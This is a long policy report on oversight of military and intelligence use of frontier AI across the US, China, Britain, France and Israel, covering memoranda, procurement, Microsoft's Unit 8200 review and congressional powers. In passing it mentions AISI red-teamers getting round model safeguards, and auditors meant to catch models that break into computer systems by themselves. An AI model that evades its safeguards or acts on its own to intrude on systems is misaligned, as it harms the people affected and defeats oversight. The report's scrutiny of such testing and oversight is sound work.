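These lists are a poor guide to how close a company is to the PLA. In February 2026 the Pentagon posted a version of its list that added Alibaba and dropped two Chinese memory-chip makers, then withdrew it the same day without explanation. In June it listed all three. Officials make one of the strongest allegations against DeepSeek, but the company has so far stayed off the Entity List for diplomatic reasons. Some Chinese companies, including the phone maker Xiaomi, have also won removal from the Pentagon's list by suing.

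### Is fusion as complete as US officials say?

The Pentagon argues that military-civil fusion gives Beijing practical access to the capabilities of virtually any major company in China. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai disputed this kind of claim in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (Center for a New American Security, 2021), arguing that American officials were treating an aspiration as though China had already achieved it.

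Much of CSET's evidence supports them. State-owned companies still win the largest contracts, and for decades private firms faced often insurmountable barriers to military work. Defense One (2025) cites a large drone from Tengden as one of the first known cases of a firm outside state ownership supplying the PLA with a complete military system. Beijing's reforms to increase competition have had mixed results, and McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the policy caused the recent growth in private suppliers. Beijing would have less need to offer companies subsidies and easier access to tenders if it could requisition whatever they make.

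But the barriers may be falling. In CSET's data, nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts they bid for and state-owned companies won 63 per cent. Both rates are inflated because each notice names only the three most competitive bidders, which leaves out many of the losers.

This evidence is also limited to how well the army gets what it wants from private companies in ordinary times. It can't show what would happen if the security services demanded something from a particular lab, and on that question Clarke's doubts about Chinese courts matter more than procurement statistics. The evidence supports the view that Beijing draws companies into military work mainly with money and opportunity, but not the assumption that every Chinese lab is already doing such work.

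### Do the security services get better models?

The public record does not show that the PLA has a better general model than Chinese civilians have. The tenders that name DeepSeek are for products built on a family of models that anyone can download. American companies use Chinese models too. Airbnb uses Alibaba's in customer service, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. By contrast, in spring 2026 the NSA was reportedly using an American model, Mythos, that had not yet been released to the public.

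The People's Liberation Army is more likely to gain an advantage from what it adds to a public model, such as secret data, links to sensors and weapons, and further training for military tasks. A Chinese lab could also show the security services a new model before releasing it. Outsiders might not learn of this, so the lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring.

Chinese labs may not keep publishing their models openly. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If labs stopped publishing the weights of their best models, the PLA could no longer download them and would need the kind of partnership with the labs that American officials already allege. It might then get models that most other people couldn't.

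### Who could refuse or inspect?

A Chinese company can decline to bid for a military contract, though it may lose favour with officials or investors. But the law requires it to cooperate with requests from the intelligence services and keep them secret, so it could not warn its customers or, as Anthropic did, explain its objections in the press. No Chinese lab has publicly set limits on the PLA's use of its models and tried to enforce them.

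Chinese courts and the legislature offer AI labs little help in contesting demands from the PLA. The courts work under the Communist Party's leadership, and the PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, rather than to an elected parliament that could question its commanders. Alibaba can ask a judge in California to make the Pentagon justify calling it a military company, and has already won part of its case, but it has no comparable way to contest a PLA demand at home.

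Most scrutiny of the PLA's work with AI labs therefore comes from journalists and researchers abroad who read what the army publishes. PLA award notices often give the price and name competing bidders, whereas the procurement records for the Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't name the losing bidders. But these readers depend on the PLA to keep posting its notices, and they can't stop a project they find there.

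## Partnerships in Britain, France and Israel

Few countries other than the United States and China have a leading AI lab. Britain relies on American labs to let it test their models before release. The French government runs a French company's models on its own machines, and Israel's military rented AI services from Microsoft's commercial cloud. These arrangements differ most in who operates the model, which affects who could notice misuse or stop it.

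### Britain's three memoranda

In 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three are voluntary and not legally binding.

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, and Dario Amodei signed the first memorandum in February 2025. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mostly about using AI to improve online public services. Both sides also agreed to continue researching security risks through the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for the government website GOV.UK, starting with advice for jobseekers.

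Only the OpenAI memorandum mentions defence. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), joint projects "may include" work in "justice, defence and security, and education technology". The partnership "may" also include a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI, but the memorandum does not commit either party to the programme or the projects.

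Google makes a firmer commitment in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which runs for 36 months. The company agrees to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models", but the two sides didn't define "priority". Google could comply by giving the testers a model two months or two days before release, with its safeguards on or off. British scientists also get priority access to Google's research tools, so early access isn't reserved for government.

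None of the memoranda provides for deploying a model on a British military or intelligence network. The government would need a separate contract to do that, and the memoranda don't show whether it has one.

### What the AI Security Institute can do

The government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that its new name better reflected its work on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* pointed to AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign of a turn towards military and security uses of AI. The partnership connects AISI's testers with defence, but a defence laboratory can also help judge whether a model's advice on weapons is dangerous.

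Cooperating labs give AISI access to models before release. Its testers measure what a model can do and look for ways around its safeguards, then report their findings to the lab, which decides what to fix. By April 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 models, according to a written answer to Parliament by Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but points out that AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model and relies on the labs' goodwill.

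AISI can't delay a release either. An MP asked what the government could do if AISI found that a model might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Narayan replied in January 2026 that AI should be regulated at the point of use, and referred to powers in sector-specific laws. Those powers are poorly suited to this danger because the lab will already have released the model by the time someone uses it to plan an attack.

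In June 2026, a member of the House of Lords said AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer complained that Anthropic had released the models "regardless". The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both before launch. Anthropic may have fixed some of the flaws before the release, but if it hadn't, AISI could only have tried to persuade it to wait.

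### Access that depends on Washington

The US government can also block allies' access to American models, even when the labs are willing to provide it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign staff at American companies and cyber defenders in allied countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic suspended access to both models. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

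In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without first letting AISI test it, though similar American bodies had been given access. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. AISI published a letter saying Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Reports later that month said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

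Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list the others. He was confident that access would continue, but conceded that a country relying on foreign technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Google's memorandum had more than two years left to run, but it could not have prevented another such interruption.

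Then, in October, the government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). This power would be hard to use against a company whose models and engineers are in California, particularly if the US government had told the company to refuse. Britain could threaten to restrict sales, but restricting them would cut off its own businesses and public services from the company's models.

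### What AISI publishes and who oversees it

AISI publishes research and a general report on trends in frontier AI. The memoranda neither entitle nor forbid it to publish its results on a particular model. When an MP asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, Narayan replied in writing that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". Without a list of tested models, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed or AISI never tested it. Some discretion is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help the people AISI is worried about, but the government could name the models it had tested without revealing any such method.

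AISI answers to ministers. In July 2026 the government moved it from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the civil service to use more AI (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*). The Cabinet Office therefore both promotes AI and employs the people who look for its dangers, as DSIT did before. Jade Leung, who became AISI's vice-chair in September, also advises the prime minister's AI Taskforce on security (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Having both roles should help her bring worrying results to the centre of government quickly, but it doesn't help anyone outside government learn of them.

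Parliament can question AISI but has had trouble arranging to meet it. Byrne (2026), who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, in the letter *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that AISI had left a July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when members would be away. In its November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee praised AISI's expertise but listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory access to models and of a power to stop deployment. As the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains, the committee wants a separate regulator to hold the enforcement powers, with AISI supplying the technical evidence. This would also spare AISI from having to punish companies whose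 cooperation it needs.

British officials get access to some models before the public does, but only for testing and only while American companies and the White House allow it. The memoranda don't show that Britain's armed forces or intelligence agencies get a better model than other customers, and they don't create independent oversight of those agencies. AISI is part of the executive, and it examines models' capabilities rather than how agencies use them.

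### France: a model on the state's own machines

France has a domestic supplier in Mistral, a Paris company that publishes the weights (trained parameters) of many of its models. In March 2025 Mistral's chief scientist signed a protocol with AMIAD, the AI agency of the Ministry of the Armed Forces. The ministry gave technological sovereignty as an aim. A three-year framework agreement followed on 16 December, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. It lets the armed forces and the ministry's other services use Mistral's models, software and engineering services. Public bodies attached to the ministry, including the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service, can use them too (The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026)).

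Mistral said that its technology would run entirely on France's own systems, not on foreign or commercial clouds (TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal*). When a staff officer asks a model hosted this way to summarise secret reports, a server that the ministry controls handles the request and returns the answer without Mistral seeing either.

Unlike a customer of a remote service, the ministry hosts the weights itself, so it can keep the logs, decide when to install a new version and train the model further on secret documents, provided the licence allows this. It can also keep the model running if Mistral goes bankrupt, is sold to a foreign buyer or objects to a military operation. An order like the American one of June 2026 would not cut off the ministry's access, because it does not rely on a foreign company to run the model.

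Mistral gives up the power to monitor for misuse, suspend accounts or update filters by itself. Any limits on use would therefore depend on the contract and on refusals trained into the model, which the ministry might be able to remove with further training. Anthropic was in much the same position once it had delivered Claude to the Pentagon, but it tried to keep two contractual limits, whereas Mistral advertises the customer's control as a benefit.

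The French state's independence is also limited. Its access to models and services may be a licence that lapses after three years rather than ownership of the weights. France doesn't make the advanced chips that run the models, and only Mistral can train their successors. Mistral's engineers remain closely involved. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) lists joint research on robotics, automation and embedded systems (computers built into other equipment).

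Mistral's general models don't seem to be exclusive to the French armed forces. The French Ministry of the Economy's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025) sets up a trial of Mistral Medium, one of the company's commercial models, across several ministries. Mistral's models have generally scored below the best American ones, so France may have accepted a somewhat weaker model to have control over it. Any advantage for the military would come from secret data and from jointly developing products with AMIAD that other customers may never be able to buy.

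The French arrangement is weakest on oversight. AMIAD manages the agreement, and its director reports to the defence minister through a committee that the minister chairs. The committee's permanent members include the chief of the defence staff and the head of arms procurement, according to an instruction of the French Ministry of the Armed Forces. The committee's members can stop a project, but they all belong to the ministry that uses the models. Parliament can question the minister once it has reason to suspect a problem, but outsiders are less likely to have such a reason when the models are hosted in-house.

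### Israel: commercial AI in a commercial cloud

Israel's military, by contrast, stored large amounts of its data with a foreign company, Microsoft. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, offers storage, translation and speech recognition, as well as access to OpenAI's models. AP reported in February 2025 that the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Officers used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, which they could then check against Israel's own targeting systems.

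OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military. That is compatible with AP's findings, because a customer can use OpenAI's models through Microsoft without signing an agreement with OpenAI. The increase came after OpenAI had deleted its ban on "military and warfare" that January. Usage figures measure how much a customer buys, so they can't show whether a language model translated a phone call, summarised a supply report or suggested whom to attack.

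Microsoft first looked into the matter after complaints from employees and the public. In May 2025 it said it had interviewed staff, reviewed documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or in other companies' clouds.

On 6 August the Guardian, with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had been using Azure since 2022 to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls, largely in a data centre in the Netherlands. They based the report on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people from both the company and the unit. Some sources said that officers had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes.

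Within ten days Microsoft ordered a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, which the Guardian identified as Unit 8200. He didn't specify the AI services, so it is unclear whether they included OpenAI's models. Microsoft's other contracts with the Israeli military continued, as did its cybersecurity work for Israel.

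### How Microsoft investigated without reading the data

Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, but the company also promises customers that it won't read what they store. Smith said the reviewers had kept that promise. They worked only from Microsoft's own business records, meaning its accounts, internal documents, emails and staff messages.

The reviewers could learn from accounts of what the ministry paid for how much storage it was using, that the storage was in the Netherlands, and that the ministry was also buying AI services. This information is useful but ambiguous, because a huge archive of phone calls and a huge archive of drone footage can produce similar bills. Heavy use of speech recognition would suggest phone calls, but it wouldn't identify the speakers or explain why the unit had recorded them.

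Emails and internal documents can show the purpose if somebody wrote it down. An engineer who designs a separate, secure area for an intelligence agency has to know roughly how much data it will hold and what kind. But this evidence depends on what the customer chose to tell the company's staff and on how candid those staff were with the reviewers. The Guardian reported in August that senior executives were worried that some employees in Israel had not disclosed everything they knew about Unit 8200 during the first review.

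Smith said the records supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. He did not claim to have confirmed what the recordings contained or how officers had used them. He also thanked the newspaper, because its sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from accessing.

Microsoft's two reviews are a fair test of whether a supplier can enforce its own terms. Many of the relevant records must already have existed in May, when Microsoft found nothing. One reason may be that it was then asking whether its products had harmed people in Gaza, and storing millions of calls can break a rule against mass surveillance without proof that anyone was hurt. The other is that reporters had not yet told the company which unit, which data centre and what kind of data to look for. Once they had, its business records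 were enough to corroborate the accusation.

Microsoft could oversee customers' use of its services somewhat better without opening their files. For example, it could require a closer review whenever an intelligence agency buys mass storage together with transcription, and ask the agency to state its purpose in writing. The agency could lie, but Microsoft would then have clear grounds for ending the service. Reading the data would be more reliable, but much worse for other cloud customers, such as hospitals, law firms and other governments, which rely on the same promise of privacy. OpenAI says it runs classifiers on its Pentagon deployment. If they work as the company claims, they would give it more information about how its models are used than billing records would.

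Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft could switch the services off once it decided to act, but the unit had time to prepare. According to the Guardian, the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. The surveillance may therefore have continued without Microsoft.

Nothing in these reports suggests that Unit 8200 had a more capable model than Microsoft's other customers. It differed from them in having the intercepted calls and enough rented storage and computing to search a whole population's conversations. Insiders and journalists found out what the unit was doing but had no power to stop it. Microsoft, which did, learned from a newspaper where to intervene.

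## What Congress and other overseers can see and stop

The US Congress has the formal power to find out how security agencies use AI and to stop particular uses. Its committees can demand secret information, and Congress can ban a programme by law or refuse to fund it. Since 2024 its members have asked many questions about the Pentagon's use of American frontier models, but they have received few public answers, and Congress is not known to have stopped any use.

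### Letters from the minority

Most of the public questions came from Democratic senators, who were in the minority. Elizabeth Warren wrote to Pete Hegseth on 23 March 2026, after he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Two days later, Mark Warner and five colleagues sent nine questions to each of OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and xAI, and asked for answers by 3 April.

In the letters, which Senator Warner's office published, the senators asked which models each company had supplied and at what classification level, and offered to receive secret answers by courier. They asked whether anyone had trained or tested the models for bulk surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight, with what results, and whether the contracts required a person to supervise autonomous strikes. Their last question was whether a company's usage policy let it "second-guess"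 or impede military decisions, which was the Pentagon's main complaint against Anthropic. The senators conceded that the "ultimate responsibility" for binding rules lay with Congress, and defended suppliers' limits only as a stopgap.

Warren wrote to Hegseth again on 6 July, with ten questions due on 20 July. She asked for the full text of all eight agreements announced in May, including changes proposed during the talks, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies narrower terms than it offered Anthropic. Other questions concerned practice:

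- whether the Pentagon uses AI at any stage of choosing targets, and how it checks the results
- whether it analyses bulk data about Americans, including purchased location records
- how it picks a model for a task, and how it compares the accuracy of different suppliers' models

She also asked whether officials had discussed the award to Reflection with Donald Trump Jr., but offered no evidence that they had.

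Warren wrote that by then the Pentagon had answered earlier requests without giving any details of the contracts beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". Her letter mentions no replies from the companies to Warner's group. It is unclear whether Hegseth met her deadline, but any answer he gave didn't make the contracts public, since the terms of the older ones came out only in September, through a journalists' lawsuit.

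A senator's letter has no legal force. Committees can issue subpoenas, but normally only with the support of the chair, and Republicans chaired them throughout 2026. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take over the chairs on 3 January 2027. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, plans to revive its investigations subcommittee, hold more public hearings with senior officials and examine contracts with private companies, Greenberg Traurig reported. Even a subpoena may not produce a document quickly, because if the Pentagon refuses, Congress has to sue or ask the Justice Department, part of the same administration, to prosecute.

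### What the 2026 defence act requires

Congress gets more reliable information when it writes a reporting requirement into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. The act for fiscal year 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to *The NDAA*, an analysis by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) for the Institute for Law and AI.

Section 1533 comes closest to a general review of the models. It requires the Pentagon to form a team, led by its chief digital and AI officer, to write a standard method for assessing AI models. The method must cover performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also set up a process for reviewing and approving uses, and the Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of each main milestone. Congress set no minimum standard for models to meet.

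The team has until June 2027 to finish its method, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Hegseth, however, wants new models in service within 30 days of their release, so the models officials assess will probably not be the ones whose adoption prompted Congress to act.

"Major" also means at least 500 users a year. GenAI.mil easily meets that threshold, but a model that helps forty officers choose targets may not. Basumallik and colleagues point out that powerful systems with few users could be the hardest to monitor. A threshold based on how much harm a mistake could do would catch more of the cases that Congress worries about.

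Section 1535 creates a steering committee of senior officials to prepare for much more advanced AI and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The Pentagon had to set it up by 1 April 2026, but by 30 June no public document showed that it had. The committee has no budget or staff of its own and is required to meet only once every three months. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the plans, so interest in oversight isn't confined to Democrats.

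The defence committees have the strongest rights over autonomous weapons. Under earlier acts, the Pentagon must brief them within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 and send them annual reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The 2026 act also requires it to notify them within 30 days of waiving the directive's requirements. The notice must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, and must include the reason for the waiver, its expected duration and a description of the weapon. These duties wouldn't normally cover a language model that recommends targets to an officer, because it doesn't count as an autonomous weapon under the directive.

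None of these provisions lets a committee veto a deployment. Congress can block one by passing a law, which the president may veto, or by withholding money. Withholding money is a blunt method. The temporary funding law that runs to 11 December 2026, for example, bars the Pentagon from starting most new programmes, whatever their merits, and lets existing ones continue at last year's funding level.

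### The 2027 defence bill and its rivals

The most detailed American rules on military AI so far are in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act, which the committee approved in June 2026. The draft largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted the text. It would require autonomous systems to let human operators supervise them and intervene, and to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, according to Arms Control Today. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

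The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Still, records of how a system chose its targets would help investigators examine a bad strike in a way that user counts don't.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the draft would ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. Arms Control Today considered it less specific on surveillance than other Democrats' proposals. Even a broad ban can leave open whether searching data that an agency already holds counts as tracking, and OpenAI's contract also leaves this open.

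The House version is more limited. It gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and asks for procedures to identify the commanders responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the bill would also set up a programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities from development through operation.

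Several senators introduced bills of their own in June:

- The U.S. Senate (2026) text on Coons's website, apparently the Coons-Reed bill, sorts autonomous weapons into two levels according to the risk to human life. The Pentagon would do the sorting.
- Adam Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act Text* (2026), counts a weapon as autonomous if it can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon's definition requires it to select and engage them. A weapon that chose targets by itself but left the firing to a person could therefore fall under Schiff's bill and outside the directive. He also names the judiciary committees among those concerned, alongside armed services and intelligence.
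- Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the U.S. Congress' *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons as well as their launch. The Senate committee didn't adopt that ban.
- Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam proposed requirements for human judgment, and the committee took over substantial parts of their text. Elissa Slotkin also introduced a bill.

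None of these proposals was law at the start of December. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July. In the Senate, a motion to begin debate failed by 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, when Democrats withheld their votes in a dispute over the war with Iran and the size of the budget. They used the minority's main blocking power against a bill that contained their colleagues' AI rules.

Staff from both chambers were negotiating a compromise in the autumn, and no agreed text seems to have appeared by late November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) predicted no floor vote before December but described a final act as likely. Smith was less sure that President Trump would sign one. All the bills expire on 3 January. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee and could then reintroduce the rules from a stronger position. He would lose months, however, and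 would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority.

At least one supplier, OpenAI, says it wants Congress to legislate. In July it published principles that support laws on the "highest-risk" military uses of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The article, from November, still left open which uses the company meant.

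### The 2024 memorandum and what is left of it

Some rules of this kind were presidential policy for about nineteen months. On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25. The White House issued it with a *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which covered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

The framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer someone's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone. It also barred them from letting AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status, and from removing human involvement in actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

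A second category, "high-impact" uses, was allowed with safeguards. It covered AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger national security, safety or people's rights, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. Before using such a system, an agency had to assess its risks and test it under realistic conditions. The agency then had to train the operators, keep people in charge and monitor the results.

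An agency's chief AI officer could waive one of these conditions in writing, for example if meeting it would unacceptably hinder critical operations. Each agency also had to send the national security adviser a yearly inventory of its high-impact uses, including those under waivers.

Everyone who granted a waiver or received an inventory under this system worked for the president, so it wasn't independent oversight. But it produced records, so a committee or an inspector general could ask for a particular inventory or waiver, which is much easier than asking an agency how it uses AI in general.

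Trump's NSPM-11 of 5 June 2026 rescinded and replaced Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) and Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), so no part of NSM-25 is still presidential policy. The framework almost certainly lapsed too, because it drew its authority from the memorandum, though agencies may have kept some of the procedures they built for it.

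Some of the prohibitions survive in other forms. Existing laws still limit when agencies can punish protesters, and Directive 3000.09 still applies to weapons. Neither the rule against inferring religion from biometrics nor the inventory has an obvious replacement in statute. Guidance from the White House budget office requires civilian agencies to publish lists of their AI uses, but it exempts the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

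NSPM-11 has its own accountability heading. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), Crowell & Moring expected the government to turn its framework of "adoption, adaptation, assurance, and accountability" into contract requirements. These would bind suppliers more than agencies. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum gave only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

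### Inspectors, auditors and testers

The Pentagon's inspector general employs investigators with security clearances who can read classified files and interview the people who use a model, so the office is better placed than any senator to find out what happened in a particular unit. It reports to both Congress and the defence secretary, but it can only recommend changes.

The law also lets the defence secretary prohibit an audit or investigation that involves operational plans, intelligence or other sensitive matters if he judges this necessary for national security. The inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days. That exception would clearly cover the use of AI in targeting. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others, so the successor has reason to be careful about which inquiries to open. Neither Warren's July letter nor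 Warner's questions cite an inspector general's review of a frontier model.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, which makes it more independent of the agencies it reviews. It can examine a supplier's records if the agreement includes an audit clause, which the Pentagon may waive. It has less access to intelligence agencies. Under a 2011 directive from the Director of National Intelligence, they generally don't give it information for reviews of core activities such as collection and analysis. The GAO can hold up an ordinary contract award when a losing bidder protests. For the kind of agreement the labs signed, it normally considers only whether the Pentagon was entitled to use that kind of agreement. In either case, a protest concerns the purchase and would not reveal how a unit later used the model.

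The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, evaluates whether weapons work in realistic conditions and sends the findings to Congress. A major weapons programme can't enter full production until the office has reported. A language model bought for $2 million and delivered through a cloud service is too small a purchase for that rule to apply.

The office is also shrinking. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to 46, and the administration's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. The Senate draft would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous systems work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Without more staff, it would have to rely heavily on tests by the armed services and the suppliers.

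### Courts and reporters

Courts have stopped more than any other overseer has. Judge Rita Lin struck down much of the campaign against Anthropic, but both of the company's lawsuits were about how the government treated it as a supplier. No judge in either case decided whether the Pentagon had used a model lawfully.

People affected by such a use would have trouble suing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists who feared surveillance couldn't sue because they hadn't shown that the government had intercepted, or was about to intercept, their communications. People will rarely know that a model has searched their location records. The government can also ask a court to exclude evidence as a state secret. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court meets in secret and could handle such evidence, but it doesn't review purchases from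 data brokers.

Reporters got further with their records lawsuit than Warren did with the contracts. But an agency can black out whatever it has properly classified, as the government did with the passages on testing and oversight. A records request also yields only what someone wrote down and kept, often more than a year late. Reporters can't order the Pentagon to change anything, though they can embarrass it into a change, as the outcry over OpenAI's deal did in March.

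### The voluntary bodies

The administration and the companies have created several new bodies since February, but none is known to review how agencies use models on classified networks.

The Pentagon's planned working group with its suppliers comes closest, since its members build and run the classified systems. Such a group can help a supplier learn what the military wants or warn the military about a weakness, but it has no announced duty to tell anyone else.

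Under the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and SpaceX, voluntarily agreed to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported.

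These auditors are meant to catch a model that breaks into computer systems by itself, which is a real danger after the incidents of 2026. A model that profiles protesters because an analyst asked it to would pass that test. The White House statement that CNA summarised doesn't mention classified or military use. An auditor hired by Google would also need security clearances and the Pentagon's permission to examine Gemini on a secret network, and the accord isn't known to provide either.

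Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role.

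Secrecy would not keep information from the Force, because Clayton, its head, is the Director of National Intelligence and oversees the intelligence agencies. Emil Michael, another of its leaders, negotiated with Anthropic and presented the May agreements to the public. The Force answers to the president and his chief of staff. It could see almost anything and persuade the president to stop what it objected to, but its leaders would be reviewing their own agencies and contracts.

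### Are cleared committees enough?

The government has a serious argument for secrecy. An enemy who knows which model a headquarters uses can buy the commercial version, look for inputs that confuse it and use them to hide forces. A list of the requests the model refuses would be just as useful to the enemy. Americans elect representatives partly so that a few of them can learn such things on everyone's behalf. By law, the president must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and the Pentagon must tell the defence committees about certain sensitive military and cyber operations within 48 hours. On this view, the public doesn't need to see the contracts because cleared legislators can read them.

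Secrecy towards the public is often justified, but oversight by committees is enough only if they get the information they need. The March letters are discouraging on this point. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and several of his co-signers sit on the Armed Services Committee. They have the clearances that committee oversight relies on, but these don't oblige an agency to volunteer information, and the senators still asked the companies which models the Pentagon had. They may have known part of the answer and wanted it on the record. Warren, also on Armed Services, complained more directly that the Pentagon had refused Congress "meaningful details".

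Suppose a committee wants to judge the use of a model that ranks possible targets for officers at a combatant command. It would start with the contract, to see whether a limit on autonomous weapons binds the Pentagon or only says what "should not" happen. No general rule requires the Pentagon to send the committee agreements of the size the labs signed. One draft of the 2027 defense authorization bill would require the Pentagon to report other transaction agreements publicly in the same way as ordinary contracts, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). Those reports would reveal suppliers and amounts, but probably not the conditions of use. One draft would also eliminate about 40 existing reporting requirements.

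The committee would need to know the exact version of the model, because a new version can behave differently from the one that passed the tests. Product names like "ChatGPT" or "Gemini" aren't precise enough. The assessments under the 2026 act might record versions, but they are more than a year away.

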